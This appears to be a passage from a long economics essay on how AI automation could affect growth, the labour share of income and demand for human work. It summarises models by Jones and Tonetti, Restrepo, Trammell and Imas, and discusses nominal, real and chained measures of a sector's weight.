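Jones attributes this to weak links in production, which are tasks that limit total output no matter how much the others produce. The idea goes back to a 1993 model that the economist Michael Kremer named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Aghion and colleagues built weak links into a model of automation. GDP depends on many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them, ε, is below one. People do each task until firms automate it, and machines do it from then on. If β is the fraction of tasks that firms have automated and K/L is the amount of capital per worker, then:

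Capital's income / labour's income = (β / (1 − β))^(1/ε) × (K/L)^(−(1 − ε)/ε)

The first part reflects the spread of automation, and the second reflects the falling price of what machines make. For example, at an elasticity of 0.5, raising the share of automated tasks from 50% to 90% would multiply the ratio by 81. An 81-fold increase in capital per worker would return the ratio to its original level.

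Aghion and colleagues show that the two effects can balance if firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. In their example, capital's share of income climbs from zero and levels off at about one-third. People eventually do a tiny fraction of all tasks but still earn about two-thirds of income, because those tasks limit total output. Each automated industry keeps losing share, so the automated part of the economy holds its third only because new industries keep joining it. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that economists don't know enough about automation to say which effect will be stronger in practice.

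### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

Jones and Tonetti fitted a similar model to US data, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Firms switch a task from people to machines once machines cost no more than people. The two cost the same at that point, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people do.

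They estimate that in US private business, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Capital earned 35% of income on average, and 35% of 3.6 points is about 1.3 points, enough to account for all of the sector's productivity growth of 1.2% a year.

Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but firms had not used them for new tasks. At least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell to almost zero, instead of rising to 42%, and making those tasks even cheaper would have hardly raised productivity.

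A law in 1950 that reserved for people every task they still did in private business would have had roughly this effect. Protecting one sector would cost far less, but the cost would rise with the number of tasks covered and with how much other production depended on them.

The 87% figure is only as reliable as the estimates of automation behind it. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how many of them machines did in each decade. For private business, the estimated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation had proceeded at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement would drop from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case. Their conclusion is less sensitive to the elasticity. The loss would be at least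 57% at an elasticity of 0.1 and at least 134% at 0.5, where a loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen.

### How far weak links slow growth

The same model gives a simple formula for what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks currently account for a share s of GDP, then:

New GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(ε/(1 − ε))

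Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work that AI might do at one-third of GDP. Automating it completely would raise GDP by less than a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, raise it by half at 0.5, and more than triple it at 0.75. In the published version of his essay, Jones calculates a gain of 19% even if AI replaces half of all inputs, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Under the formula, that gain implies an elasticity of only about 0.2.

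In this extreme case, the automated tasks would also earn nothing because their output would be free, so all spending would go to the tasks machines could not do.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated futures in which automation and research speed each other up. In one simulation, machines improve as fast as they have across private business. Growth then reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is just 13% higher than on its current trend.

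In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy could reach infinite income, so this date is better read as the point where growth in the model accelerates without limit. The simulation also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the US average over the past 150 years. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect reality to fall between them.

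What happens to human work in the long run depends on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. In the slower simulation, there are three possibilities:

| Can machines do every task? | Capital's share of income | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| No, about 3% of tasks always need people | Falls to zero | Eventually slows to about 0.5% a year |
| Almost, but the last tasks are never quite automated | Stays at about 37% | Rises slowly toward 19% a year |
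| Yes, after a finite time | Rises to 100% | Explodes |

People therefore end up with nearly all income or none of it, depending on a few percent of tasks, but the three paths look almost identical for the first 75 years. If the slower simulation is roughly right, we can't tell from today's growth rates and income shares which path the economy is on.

Labour's share of income also differs from the human-run sector's share of output, because people do some work in AI-run businesses and human-run schools use machines. The models show what scarce human tasks might earn, wherever people do them.

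### Slow growth in a transformed economy

Coey objects to using the cost disease to play down the effects of AI. In his example, workers either build houses or write code, and people want exactly one unit of code with each house. Productivity rises only in coding. At first, half the workers do each job, but eventually almost all build houses. The economy then produces nearly twice as many houses as before, each with its unit of code, and growth approaches zero.

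Growth also approaches zero if people can substitute a little between houses and code. Overall growth is the average of the two sectors' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. Code output explodes, but its price falls so fast that spending on it becomes negligible, so its growth adds almost nothing to the average. Coey argues that people could be far richer in such an economy than they are today, even though measured growth had stopped. He compares it to the history of artificial lighting, where Nordhaus found enormous benefits that mostly didn't appear in GDP.

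How much richer people become depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution between houses and code. If people value the two equally and they are equally easy to produce at the start, unlimited progress in coding eventually makes people 2^(1/(1 − ε)) times better off. That is twice as well off at an elasticity of zero, about 2.7 times at 0.3, four times at 0.5 and 1,024 times at 0.9. People can therefore be vastly rich even when growth is zero, but only if the elasticity is fairly close to one. At the elasticity that Jones and Tonetti use, the gain would be large but not extraordinary.

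Coey also accepts that cumulative GDP growth might still track the improvement in living standards, provided that getting richer does not itself change how people divide their spending. GDP would then record the improvement as it happened, and growth would fade only after most of the improvement had occurred.

His argument is more clearly right about the gap between the two sectors' productivity growth. In his example, that gap never narrows, even as overall growth falls to zero. So slow GDP growth would not show that productivity had stopped growing faster in AI-run production than in human-run production.

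### When the weak links are no longer human

Under the weak-links argument, human workers benefit only as long as they do the tasks that hold everything else back. Jones gives the example of radiologists, whom the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 hospitals should stop training. There are now more of them, and they earn more. They do many things besides reading scans, so automating part of the job made the rest more valuable. When AI can do every task in a job, as Jones expects for Uber drivers, wages fall instead.

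Productivity growth in a stagnant activity can also speed up. Baumol thought that an activity's technology largely determined whether its productivity could keep rising, and he classed retailing as a stagnant service. But in Jones and Tonetti's data, productivity in US retailing grew by 1.7% a year from 1987 to 2017, the same rate as in car manufacturing.

Bayesian Investor expects a much broader change of this kind. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of those tasks economic growth requires, and that robots will be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person. Growth would still have weak links, such as the supply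 of energy, but few would involve human labour, so the income from scarcity would go to the owners of assets such as power stations.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they would miss a recent acceleration. Bayesian Investor relies partly on measurements by the evaluation group METR, which show AI systems completing increasingly long tasks. Those measurements are good evidence about cognitive work, but extending them to nursing or electrical repairs assumes that robots will improve similarly.

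A law that keeps people in a job after machines can do it does not make the rest of the economy depend on that job. If every hospital patient had to have a human nurse, a shortage of nurses would raise their pay but would not slow down a chip factory that employed no people.

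## Human work when machines can do every task

Scarce human tasks hold wages up only until machines can do them. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy where AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. In this model, people still earn wages, but the labour share of national income falls toward zero. Other economists point out that people value some things, such as a live concert, partly because a human provides them. If that preference is strong enough, human work could keep a large share of spending, or even gain nearly all of it.

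### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do any valuable work with a finite, though possibly very large, amount of computing power. He accepts that patients may miss the warmth of a human therapist, but assumes that a capable enough AI system could make up for it in other ways. In his model, work that benefits from a human touch therefore takes more computing power to automate.

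If replacing one person at a task takes α units of computing power, then L people with Q units do as much of the task as L + Q/α people.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing indefinitely unless the supply of bottleneck work also grows or its value rises without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people, advancing science and keeping a country secure. Supplementary work can stay the same size without holding growth back or becoming extremely expensive. It might include hospitality, the arts, customer support and the work of judges.

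As computing power becomes abundant, firms eventually use it for every bottleneck. Suppose only people ran power stations. Because the number of people is limited, energy production would lag behind the growing output of machines. An extra hour of work in a power station would gain value until it was worth more than the computing power needed to do it, and firms would then bring in machines. Supplementary work may never reach that point, so people could keep some of it permanently.

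Restrepo argues that, despite comparative advantage, machines would do some of the same tasks as people if machine capacity were large enough. Two countries can gain from specialising and trading even if one is better at producing everything, but a large enough country still makes both goods. If a small neighbour produces only wine and cannot supply all the wine that the large country wants, the large country will make some too.

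### Why wages stop following growth

Once machines work on every bottleneck, a person who does a job that would take 1,000 units of computing power frees those units for something else. Human work then has the same effect as extra computing power. If all work is bottleneck work, the economy's output is:

Output = A × (Q + H)

Q is now the economy's total computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Before AGI, production needed both workers and computers, so more computers made each worker more valuable. After AGI, their contributions add together, so extra computers raise output without raising wages.

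Workers earn A × H in total. If Q starts equal to H, they receive half of all income. If Q then grows a hundredfold, they receive about 1%, although their pay has not fallen. People in supplementary jobs also earn wages, but less than it would cost to replace them with computing power, since otherwise employers would replace them.

Wages can keep rising if AI also does scientific research, because better technology makes both workers and computers more productive. In one simple case of Restrepo's model, when computing power grows by 20% a year, output grows by 40% and wages by 20%. The labour share still falls toward zero, because wages grow only with technology, while output also grows directly with computing power.

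The price of computing caps wages only where employers are free to replace people with machines. If a law reserved teaching for humans, that cap would no longer apply to teachers' pay. But people earning the capped wage elsewhere would compete for teaching jobs, so teachers would keep higher pay only if the law also restricted entry or the state set salaries above the market rate.

The title of Restrepo's paper refers to human work becoming less important. He argues that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." In his equation, a general strike would reduce output by A × H, a negligible share once computing power is abundant.

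### Restrepo's bound on the labour share

The labour share cannot exceed the human share of all computing power, H / (Q + H), where H is human computing power and Q is machine computing power. Restrepo estimates H by multiplying the world's population by the computing power of a human brain, which he puts at 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second. With eight billion people, H is between 8 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^27 operations a second.

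He estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second and might eventually reach 10^54, at which point the labour share would be less than one part in 10^26. But today's computers have thousands to millions of times less capacity than the world's brains, so on these figures the bound is currently above 99.9% and does not restrict wages. Computing power would have to grow between 8,000-fold and 8-million-fold before the bound fell to 50%. Capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since 2007, and at that pace it would take roughly 20 to 40 years to get there.

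The brain is also only a rough guide to the computing power needed to replace a worker. If AI systems need far more than a brain uses to do the same job, H is larger and the labour share takes longer to fall.

The path to this outcome could be smooth or abrupt. If a shortage of computing power limits automation, firms replace people gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but firms lack the right algorithm for a job, that job can disappear as soon as someone finds the algorithm. People in the last jobs to be automated might earn very high wages for a while and then suddenly lose much of that income.

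Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they did in an economy without computers. They could always form a "no-AGI zone" and produce everything as before. If wages fell below what workers could earn there, moving them into the zone would raise total output, which cannot happen in a competitive economy that already uses its resources efficiently.

A protected human-run sector would resemble a no-AGI zone, and the proof suggests it would be similarly secure, but only in absolute terms. The proof also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. A real zone would need land and energy, and would have to bid against AI companies for them. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited because AI would also help expand the supply of both.

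### Objections from Restrepo's discussants

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that this proof shows workers would gain. It compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and the next step in automation could make workers worse off. The proof also relies on workers being paid the full value of what they produce, but the owners of AI companies might avoid paying that much if they became powerful enough.

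Their second concern is the supply of computing power, which Restrepo assumes will keep growing. Ordinary processors' performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Better algorithms have compensated for some of this slowdown, improving language models from 2014 to 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. But Thompson and colleagues expect algorithms to reach limits too, and they cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper than computer vision at some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year.

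One of their examples is out of date. They noted that the best AI system scored 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of whether AI can work out unfamiliar rules, while people averaged 62%. They suggested that closing the gap could take many orders of magnitude more computing power, but AI systems have since scored far higher. The doubts about cost are harder to dismiss, because a high score does not show that AI is cheaper than a person.

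Their other objections concern what people want. Spectators value sport because human athletes struggle and achieve something, so it is hard to say how much computing power would replace an athlete. Thompson and colleagues point out that output could still keep growing if AI did enough other tasks.

However, it could change who earns the income. Restrepo uses a single function to describe both production and consumers' satisfaction, and assumes that doubling all inputs doubles the result. This may be reasonable for factories, but people can have enough of a good, and they change what they buy as they get richer. Rare minerals and other materials could also limit output. If consumers care less and less about the supply of machine-made goods, the labour share may not fall at all.

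### An economy in which people earn almost everything

The economist Philip Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, gives an example in which the labour share rises toward one even though machines become extremely productive. It depends on human-intrinsic goods, whose value comes partly from the fact that a person provides them. Let K be the amount of machine-made goods each person has and L the amount of human-intrinsic goods. A person's well-being is:

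u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

This person cares little about human work. Machine-made goods alone can bring well-being almost to 10, and human-intrinsic goods can never add more than 1. But the supply of human work is limited, so L stays fixed, while K can grow without end.

Prices follow the value of one more unit, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human-intrinsic goods. Multiplying each price by its quantity gives spending. If L is 1, an extra unit of human work is always worth 0.37, and the labour share changes as follows:

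| Machine-made goods (K) | Value of one more machine-made unit | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 99% |

Once K is above 1, each further increase lowers the price of machine-made goods by a larger percentage than it raises their quantity, so total spending on them falls. At K = 10, people spend 99% of their money on human work, although it provides only about 6% of their well-being. They already have nearly everything they want from machines, at almost no cost.

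Human work is also usually a luxury in this example. Suppose everyone has a budget of 1 and K is 5. At the resulting prices, someone with a budget below about 0.38 would buy only machine-made goods, while someone with a very large budget would spend about five-sixths of it on human work.

Trammell and Restrepo reach opposite results because they make different assumptions about satisfaction. In Restrepo's model, more computing power keeps producing proportionally more of what people value, whereas in Trammell's example no quantity of machine-made goods can bring more than 10 units of well-being. Trammell presents this as a possibility and argues that it probably won't happen.

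### Imas's relational sector

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, is more optimistic about demand for human work. He defines the relational sector as the part of the economy where a human's involvement is part of what customers pay for. He includes artists, craftspeople, teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and people in hospitality. Such jobs employ nearly 50 million people in the US. One of his examples is Starbucks, which tried to run its cafes with more automation and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store.

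Imas expects AI to make standard products cheap, leaving people with more to spend, and he expects a growing share of that to go to relational goods. He thinks the desire for these goods is hard to satisfy because people partly want what others want and cannot have. His own experiments suggest that exclusivity adds less to an artwork's value if AI helped make it.

Imas takes his main historical evidence from *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021). The paper studies how 39 countries moved from farming into manufacturing and services after the Second World War, and separates the effects of changing prices from those of rising incomes. Imas cites its estimate that rising incomes account for over 75% of the change.

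That figure comes from a 2019 draft by Comin and colleagues. A 2020 draft lowered it slightly, to over 73%, and the abstract of the published article gives only "the bulk". The estimate is narrower than what is required for Imas's argument. It is a share of the model's predicted shifts in employment within countries, and the model explains only 57% of the total variation in employment in services relative to manufacturing. Using a different model, the economist Timo Boppart found that income and price effects had been about equally important in the US.

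Comin and colleagues also found that whether a good is a luxury depends on how rich the buyers are. In their model, a 1% rise in total spending in Tanzania in 2000 would have raised spending on manufactured goods by 1.15%, making them a luxury. In the Netherlands, it would have raised spending on the same goods by only 0.95%, making them a necessity. Dutch spending on services would have risen by 1.04%, only slightly faster than total spending. In a country that already spends most of its money on services, further growth can't increase their share by much.

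The bigger problem, which also affects past estimates of substitution, is that all this evidence concerns services in general. Until recently only people could teach or nurse, so the data cannot show how much of the spending was for human company.

Spending by rich households has the same limitation. The richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in 2022, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, examined all categories of US consumer spending and confirmed that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. By itself, this would raise labour's share of income as the country grew richer.

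But the US labour share stayed fairly stable until about 1980 and then fell. Hubmer attributes the fall to cheaper equipment, which firms used in place of workers. He estimates that capital and labour are gross substitutes, which contradicts most other studies. His model reproduces both the stable period and the decline. Rising incomes increased demand for labour, but in recent decades not enough to offset the effect of technology.

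### Other things that stay scarce

Trammell accepts that human-intrinsic goods will slow the fall in the labour share, but he doesn't expect them to stop it. Like human work, land, minerals, beautiful beaches and historical artefacts stay scarce when machines are plentiful, as do patented products and new inventions that nobody can yet mass-produce. If people spent more on those, the extra money would not go to human workers. Mining makes up 1.2% of US GDP, while arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1%, and only about half of that goes on wages.

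Contests could also absorb an unlimited amount of machine output. The value of an army's equipment depends on how it compares with the enemy's, so after both sides double their forces, each may want more as much as before. If the value of one more weapon halves each time the total doubles, military spending stays a constant share of the economy. If the larger force almost always wins, that value might not fall at all, and the military share would rise indefinitely. Trammell thinks cybersecurity, marketing and legal disputes might work similarly, although extra spending on lawyers could become useless once both sides had made their best arguments.

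Some people may also never have enough of what machines provide. A person might want to live for thousands of years, or a philanthropist might want to create as many happy artificial minds as possible. For them, the value of machine-made goods would fall slowly or not at all.

### The time that human goods take up

In Trammell's first example, human work is always worth something because people can enjoy it without giving up anything else. In reality, watching a concert takes an evening. He therefore gives a second example, in which L is the fraction of a person's time spent on human-intrinsic goods and N is the quality of the machine-made alternative:

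u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

If N is 10 and K is 1, spending all one's time on machine-made entertainment gives 6.3 units of well-being, compared with 1 from spending it all on human-intrinsic goods, so nobody would choose the human option even if it were free. Trammell compares this to travel on horseback, which most people would not go back to even if it were free.

The argument is strong for entertainment, where people choose how to spend each hour. It is weaker for a patient who has to be in hospital and would like a human nurse, or for a child who must attend school by law. Being cared for or taught by a human does not take their time away from a better use, although a machine might still compete for the nurse's or teacher's role.

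### New goods that raise the ceiling

Trammell's most general reply is that people will keep finding new things for machines to make. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and tents they could want and would spend the rest of their money on singers. People became far richer, but they spent the extra money on cars, phones and other new goods, and singers still receive a tiny share of income.

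The effect is easy to see if new inventions can raise the most well-being that machine-made goods can provide:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

N is now this upper limit. Suppose N and K are both 10 and L is 1, so the labour share is 9%. If K grows to 100 but nobody invents new goods, N stays at 10, people have far more of the old goods than they want, and the labour share rises to 99%. But if inventions raise N to 100 as well, the labour share falls to 1%. The same growth in machine output can therefore make human work almost all of the economy or almost none of it, depending on how fast new goods appear.

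Coca-Cola is a similar case on a smaller scale. Americans drink many times more soda in total than a century ago, and only one company can make Coca-Cola. If the extra soda had all been 7Up, drinkers would have tired of it and paid more for Coke. Instead, other companies developed many new drinks, and the original Coke fell from over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today. Trammell concludes that being the only authentic version of something is seldom enough to keep its share from falling.

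However, the new drinks competed with Coke by doing much the same job. The dispute is over whether a machine could ever do the job of a human companion or performer. Trammell acknowledges that people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, even though computers play better.

Imas thinks factory-made shirts and chairs replaced handmade ones because most households were short of money, and he expects people to return to human-made goods once they can afford everything else. His evidence is that billionaires buy handmade clothes and hire people to cook for them. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell objects that billionaires' spending shows only what people would buy if they were rich today. The spending of someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income would have been a poor guide to how an American spends $40,000 now, because most of what the American buys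 did not exist then.

Trammell has the better argument about the long run, since a model with a fixed list of goods can't capture the effect of inventing new ones. But his evidence about singers covers only a small part of what Imas means by relational work. Care and teaching take a far larger share of spending than singing does, and nobody yet knows how much of that spending would still go to human workers if machines offered a good alternative. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas says that economists lack the data to settle this. He suggests asking consumers what they would pay for a service if machines did all of it, and what they would pay if a person still did one part, such as a doctor delivering a diagnosis.

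### Who does the buying

These arguments about taste concern consumption, but people can also invest their income. An AI company that spends its profits on data centres buys few human-intrinsic goods, and if robots can build the data centres, almost none of the money reaches human workers. Patel calls the machine economy nearly a closed loop. Machines can supply everything other machines need, while people buy from both machines and people.

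Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and earn 20% a year on it. One reinvests half of this income and the other reinvests 90%. After 30 years, the heavier saver has 89% of their combined wealth, and after 60 years, more than 98%. Even if both spend the rest of their income on human services, the share of their combined income spent this way falls from 30% to 14% after 30 years and then approaches 10%, because it depends increasingly on how much the heavier saver chooses to spend.

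*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, argues that capital's need for workers has limited how far owners can get ahead of everyone else. When machines need workers, adding machines lowers the return on each one and raises wages. Capital's share of income in developed countries has therefore stayed between 20% and 40%. If machines no longer need workers, returns may not fall, and wealth may flow to whoever starts richest and saves most.

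A few owners who always wanted more machines could then be enough to push the labour share toward zero, whatever everyone else wanted. Imas doubts that many people are like this. Industrialists have usually accumulated money partly to win admiration, and then spent it on things like libraries. Trammell replies that some people have always wanted to keep accumulating, but they died, and their heirs or foundations spent the money. Longer lives or family trusts that restrict spending could remove that limit.

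Fast growth in the number of machines does not by itself make investing more attractive than hiring people. If one robot could build 100 others in a year, but the price of a robot fell by 99% relative to ballet tickets, its owner could buy about as many tickets as before. Owners might then prefer buying tickets to investing in more robots. Trammell thinks standard economic models leave out this possibility because they represent machines and consumer goods as a single product with a single price. Human work could remain a scarce part of what people consume even if building machines no longer required it.

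Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, examine when the AI-run economy would stop needing workers' savings. Building machines requires investment, and some of it comes from what workers save out of their wages, so automation could slow itself down by reducing those wages. They define "automation breakaway" as the point where the savings of people who own machines and AI systems are enough to pay for further automation.

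Another step of automation can move an economy closer to breakaway even if it lowers output, provided it shifts enough income from workers to owners who reinvest it. Wages do not have to fall after breakaway, because more AI raises total labour income if AI and human work are poor enough substitutes. But workers would no longer influence the pace of automation through their savings. The paper is purely theoretical, so it cannot be used to judge how close any real economy is to breakaway.

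A school that charges no fees depends less on private owners' tastes, because the state pays for its teaching. How much the school can pay depends on the share of the owners' income that the state collects and on how the state spends it.

### Labour's share and the human-run sector's share

Imas accepts that the labour share may fall. He argues only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy, which is a more modest claim than some of his critics suggest. Both can be true because the labour share measures how much of total income goes to workers, not how large any sector is.

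In a model of public services, *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) treats the national labour share as an average of the labour shares in each sector, weighted by the sector's size. The same arithmetic works for a human-run and an AI-run sector:

Labour share = s × h + (1 − s) × m

Suppose the human-run sector produces 20% of output and 80% of its income goes to workers. The AI-run sector produces the rest, and 50% of its income initially goes to workers because many people still work there. Labour's share of total income is then 56%. If AI-run firms automate most of their remaining jobs and only 5% of their income goes to workers, labour's share of total income falls to 20%, even though the human-run sector's share of output hasn't changed.

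If demand for human services later doubled the human-run sector's share to 40%, the labour share would recover only to 35%. It would be lower still if schools and hospitals spent more of their money on buildings and software. If half of the sector's spending went to labour (h = 50%), for example, the labour share would be 23%.

The labour share can also stay steady while the human-run sector shrinks, if AI-run firms employ people in well-paid jobs. Neither the labour share nor the size of the human-run sector measures how labour income is divided among workers. Edhan and Hellman find that total labour income can fall because there are fewer jobs, while average pay in the remaining jobs stays the same or rises. Trammell thinks a few star entertainers could earn most of the money that people spend on human work. The labour share could then stay well above zero while the pay of a typical teacher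 or nurse kept falling relative to GDP.

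## Nominal, real and resource measures of a sector's weight

The human-run sector's size relative to the rest of the economy depends on the measure used. In the two-sector model, its share of spending can quadruple while its share of physical output falls by more than 90%. Both figures are correct, but they matter for different kinds of influence, and neither measures how much damage losing the sector would do.

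### The 20% example by four measures

The human-run sector in that model starts with 20% of spending and produces a fixed amount. AI-run output grows by 10% a year, compounded continuously, so it is about 20 times larger after 30 years. Suppose the human-run sector also starts with 20% of all workers and 10% of the economy's electricity, and that neither its staff nor its electricity use changes. The AI-run sector's staff also stays the same, but its electricity use rises fivefold over the 30 years.

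| Share held by the human-run sector | At the start | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Spending (nominal share), elasticity of 0.5 | 20% | 83% |
| Spending (nominal share), elasticity of 2 | 20% | 5.3% |
| Output at starting prices (real share) | 20% | 1.2% |
| Workers (employment share) | 20% | 20% |
| Electricity (a resource share) | 10% | 2.2% |

The nominal share measures what buyers give up. A family that pays £1,000 for tutoring goes without whatever else the money would have bought. That money is also the tutor's income, so people who work in a sector with a high nominal share can bid for land, energy and AI-made goods. But national accountants value free public schools at what they cost to run, so the schools' nominal share depends on the budget ministers set, however much parents value human teachers.

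The real share compares quantities. It falls whenever AI-run output grows faster, regardless of what buyers want.

A sector's employment share depends on how many people work in it and how many work elsewhere. If AI-run firms dismissed all their staff and nobody found other work, the human-run sector would employ 100% of workers without hiring anyone new.

Resource shares measure the use or control of physical inputs such as land, energy and computing power. They need no base year, since a kilowatt-hour is the same in any year, but adding land to computer chips still requires prices. A low resource share does not always indicate weakness. A sector with 83% of spending and 2.2% of the electricity could afford far more electricity but might not need it. If its share of spending were 5.3%, it would be more likely to be outbid for electricity it did need. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI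 systems use scarce resources more efficiently than people do, markets will tend to move those resources away from human uses.

### Base years and chained quantities

A real share values quantities at the prices of one chosen year. When relative prices change a great deal, the choice of year can matter more than anything that happened in the economy. At an elasticity of 0.5, the example gives these results:

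| Prices used | Real share at the start | Real share after 30 years | Total output multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 20% | 1.2% | 16 |
| Year 15 | 83% | 20% | 4.2 |
| Year 30 | 99% | 83% | 1.2 |

In every row, human-run output falls twentyfold relative to AI-run output. An economist could accurately describe this economy as 16 times larger at the starting year's prices or 20% larger at year-30 prices. AI-run output is expensive at the starting year's prices, so its growth dominates the total. By year 30 it has become about 400 times cheaper relative to human-run output, so the same growth adds little to the total at that year's prices.

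Computers caused the same problem in US statistics. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated that the US economy grew by 4.5% in 1998 at 1995 prices, by 18.8% at 1980 prices and by 37.4% at 1970 prices. Information-processing equipment made up 34% of the dollars firms spent on equipment in 1998, but 48% of equipment investment at 1992 prices and 85% at 1960 prices.

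The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, stopped relying on a single base year in 1996. It now calculates each year's growth twice, once at the previous year's prices and once at the current year's, and takes the geometric mean of the two. It then compounds the yearly growth rates to form a chain. Each year's growth rate is close to the average growth of all products, weighted by their shares of spending. If people spend half their money on computers and half on oranges, and only computer output grows, by 10% a year, the economy grows by 5% a year, as the San Francisco Fed explains.

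Chaining makes growth rates independent of the base year, but the sectors' outputs no longer add up to the total. Suppose human-run output in the example starts at $20 billion and AI-run output at $80 billion. After 30 years, chained output is $20 billion for the human-run sector, about $1,607 billion for the AI-run sector and $417 billion for the whole economy. Dividing AI-run output by the total would give the AI-run sector a share of 385%.

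In actual data the discrepancy is smaller and easier to miss. Whelan found that the 24 components of US equipment investment added up to 15% more than the official total for 1998. He also showed that subtracting computer output from real GDP makes the rest of the economy appear to have grown by 2.1% a year from 1996 to 1998, when it actually grew by 3.2%. The error nearly triples the apparent contribution of computers to growth, from 0.6 percentage points to 1.7. Subtracting AI output from real GDP in the same way will exaggerate how far the human-run sector has fallen behind.

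BEA's *Estimating Methods* recommends using shares of current-dollar spending to compare the importance of different parts of GDP. These shares are a good way to describe where money goes. Real shares are still useful for showing how fast one sector is outgrowing another, but their levels mean little after decades of large price changes.

### The price of light

Even with the right prices, someone has to decide what counts as a unit of output. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, in the mid-1990s Nordhaus burned 20 pounds of wood, then sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and measured the light with a light meter. He wanted to find the price of light itself, which had fallen much further than the price of the fuels used to produce it.

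When a household replaces 60-watt incandescent bulbs, which each give out about 700 lumens of light, with 15-watt compact fluorescent bulbs, which give out about 800, its measured consumption of lighting falls by three-quarters if statisticians count electricity and rises slightly if they count light. Statisticians could similarly measure an AI tutor's output by hours of lessons or by what pupils learn, and each choice would produce a different real share for human teachers.

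Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, used Nordhaus's estimates to reconstruct the British market for light over three centuries. A wax candle produces about 13 lumen-hours in an hour, so the average person in 1800 used as much light in a year as one candle gives in about 85 hours. The last column below multiplies their prices by their quantities and divides the result by average income.

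| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours (in 2000 pounds) | Lumen-hours per person | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | 0.5% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | 2.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | 0.2% |

At the 1800 price of light, the amount an average person used in 2000 would have cost £104,000, about six times their income, so nobody would have bought that much. Valued at that price, lighting would make up roughly 86% of the economy in 2000, while its nominal share is tiny.

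Lighting's nominal share rose and then fell. In the 1860s, as gas and kerosene lighting spread, a 10% fall in price raised the use of light by about 17%, and rising incomes raised it further. In the twentieth century, the same fall in price usually raised use by only 4% to 8%. Fouquet and Pearson caution that their early data are thin and that their method could have influenced these estimates, but the rise and fall in spending is visible in the raw figures. The nominal share of AI-run output could follow the same path, as that of computers already has.

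### Hulten's theorem and inputs that are hard to replace

Light took 0.2% of British incomes in 2000, but losing all of it would have cost far more than 0.2% of what people valued. Spending shares do measure importance in one precise sense, which the economist Charles Hulten established in 1978. If an economy uses its resources efficiently, then for a small change in one producer's productivity:

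Percentage change in total output = (producer's sales / GDP) × percentage change in its productivity

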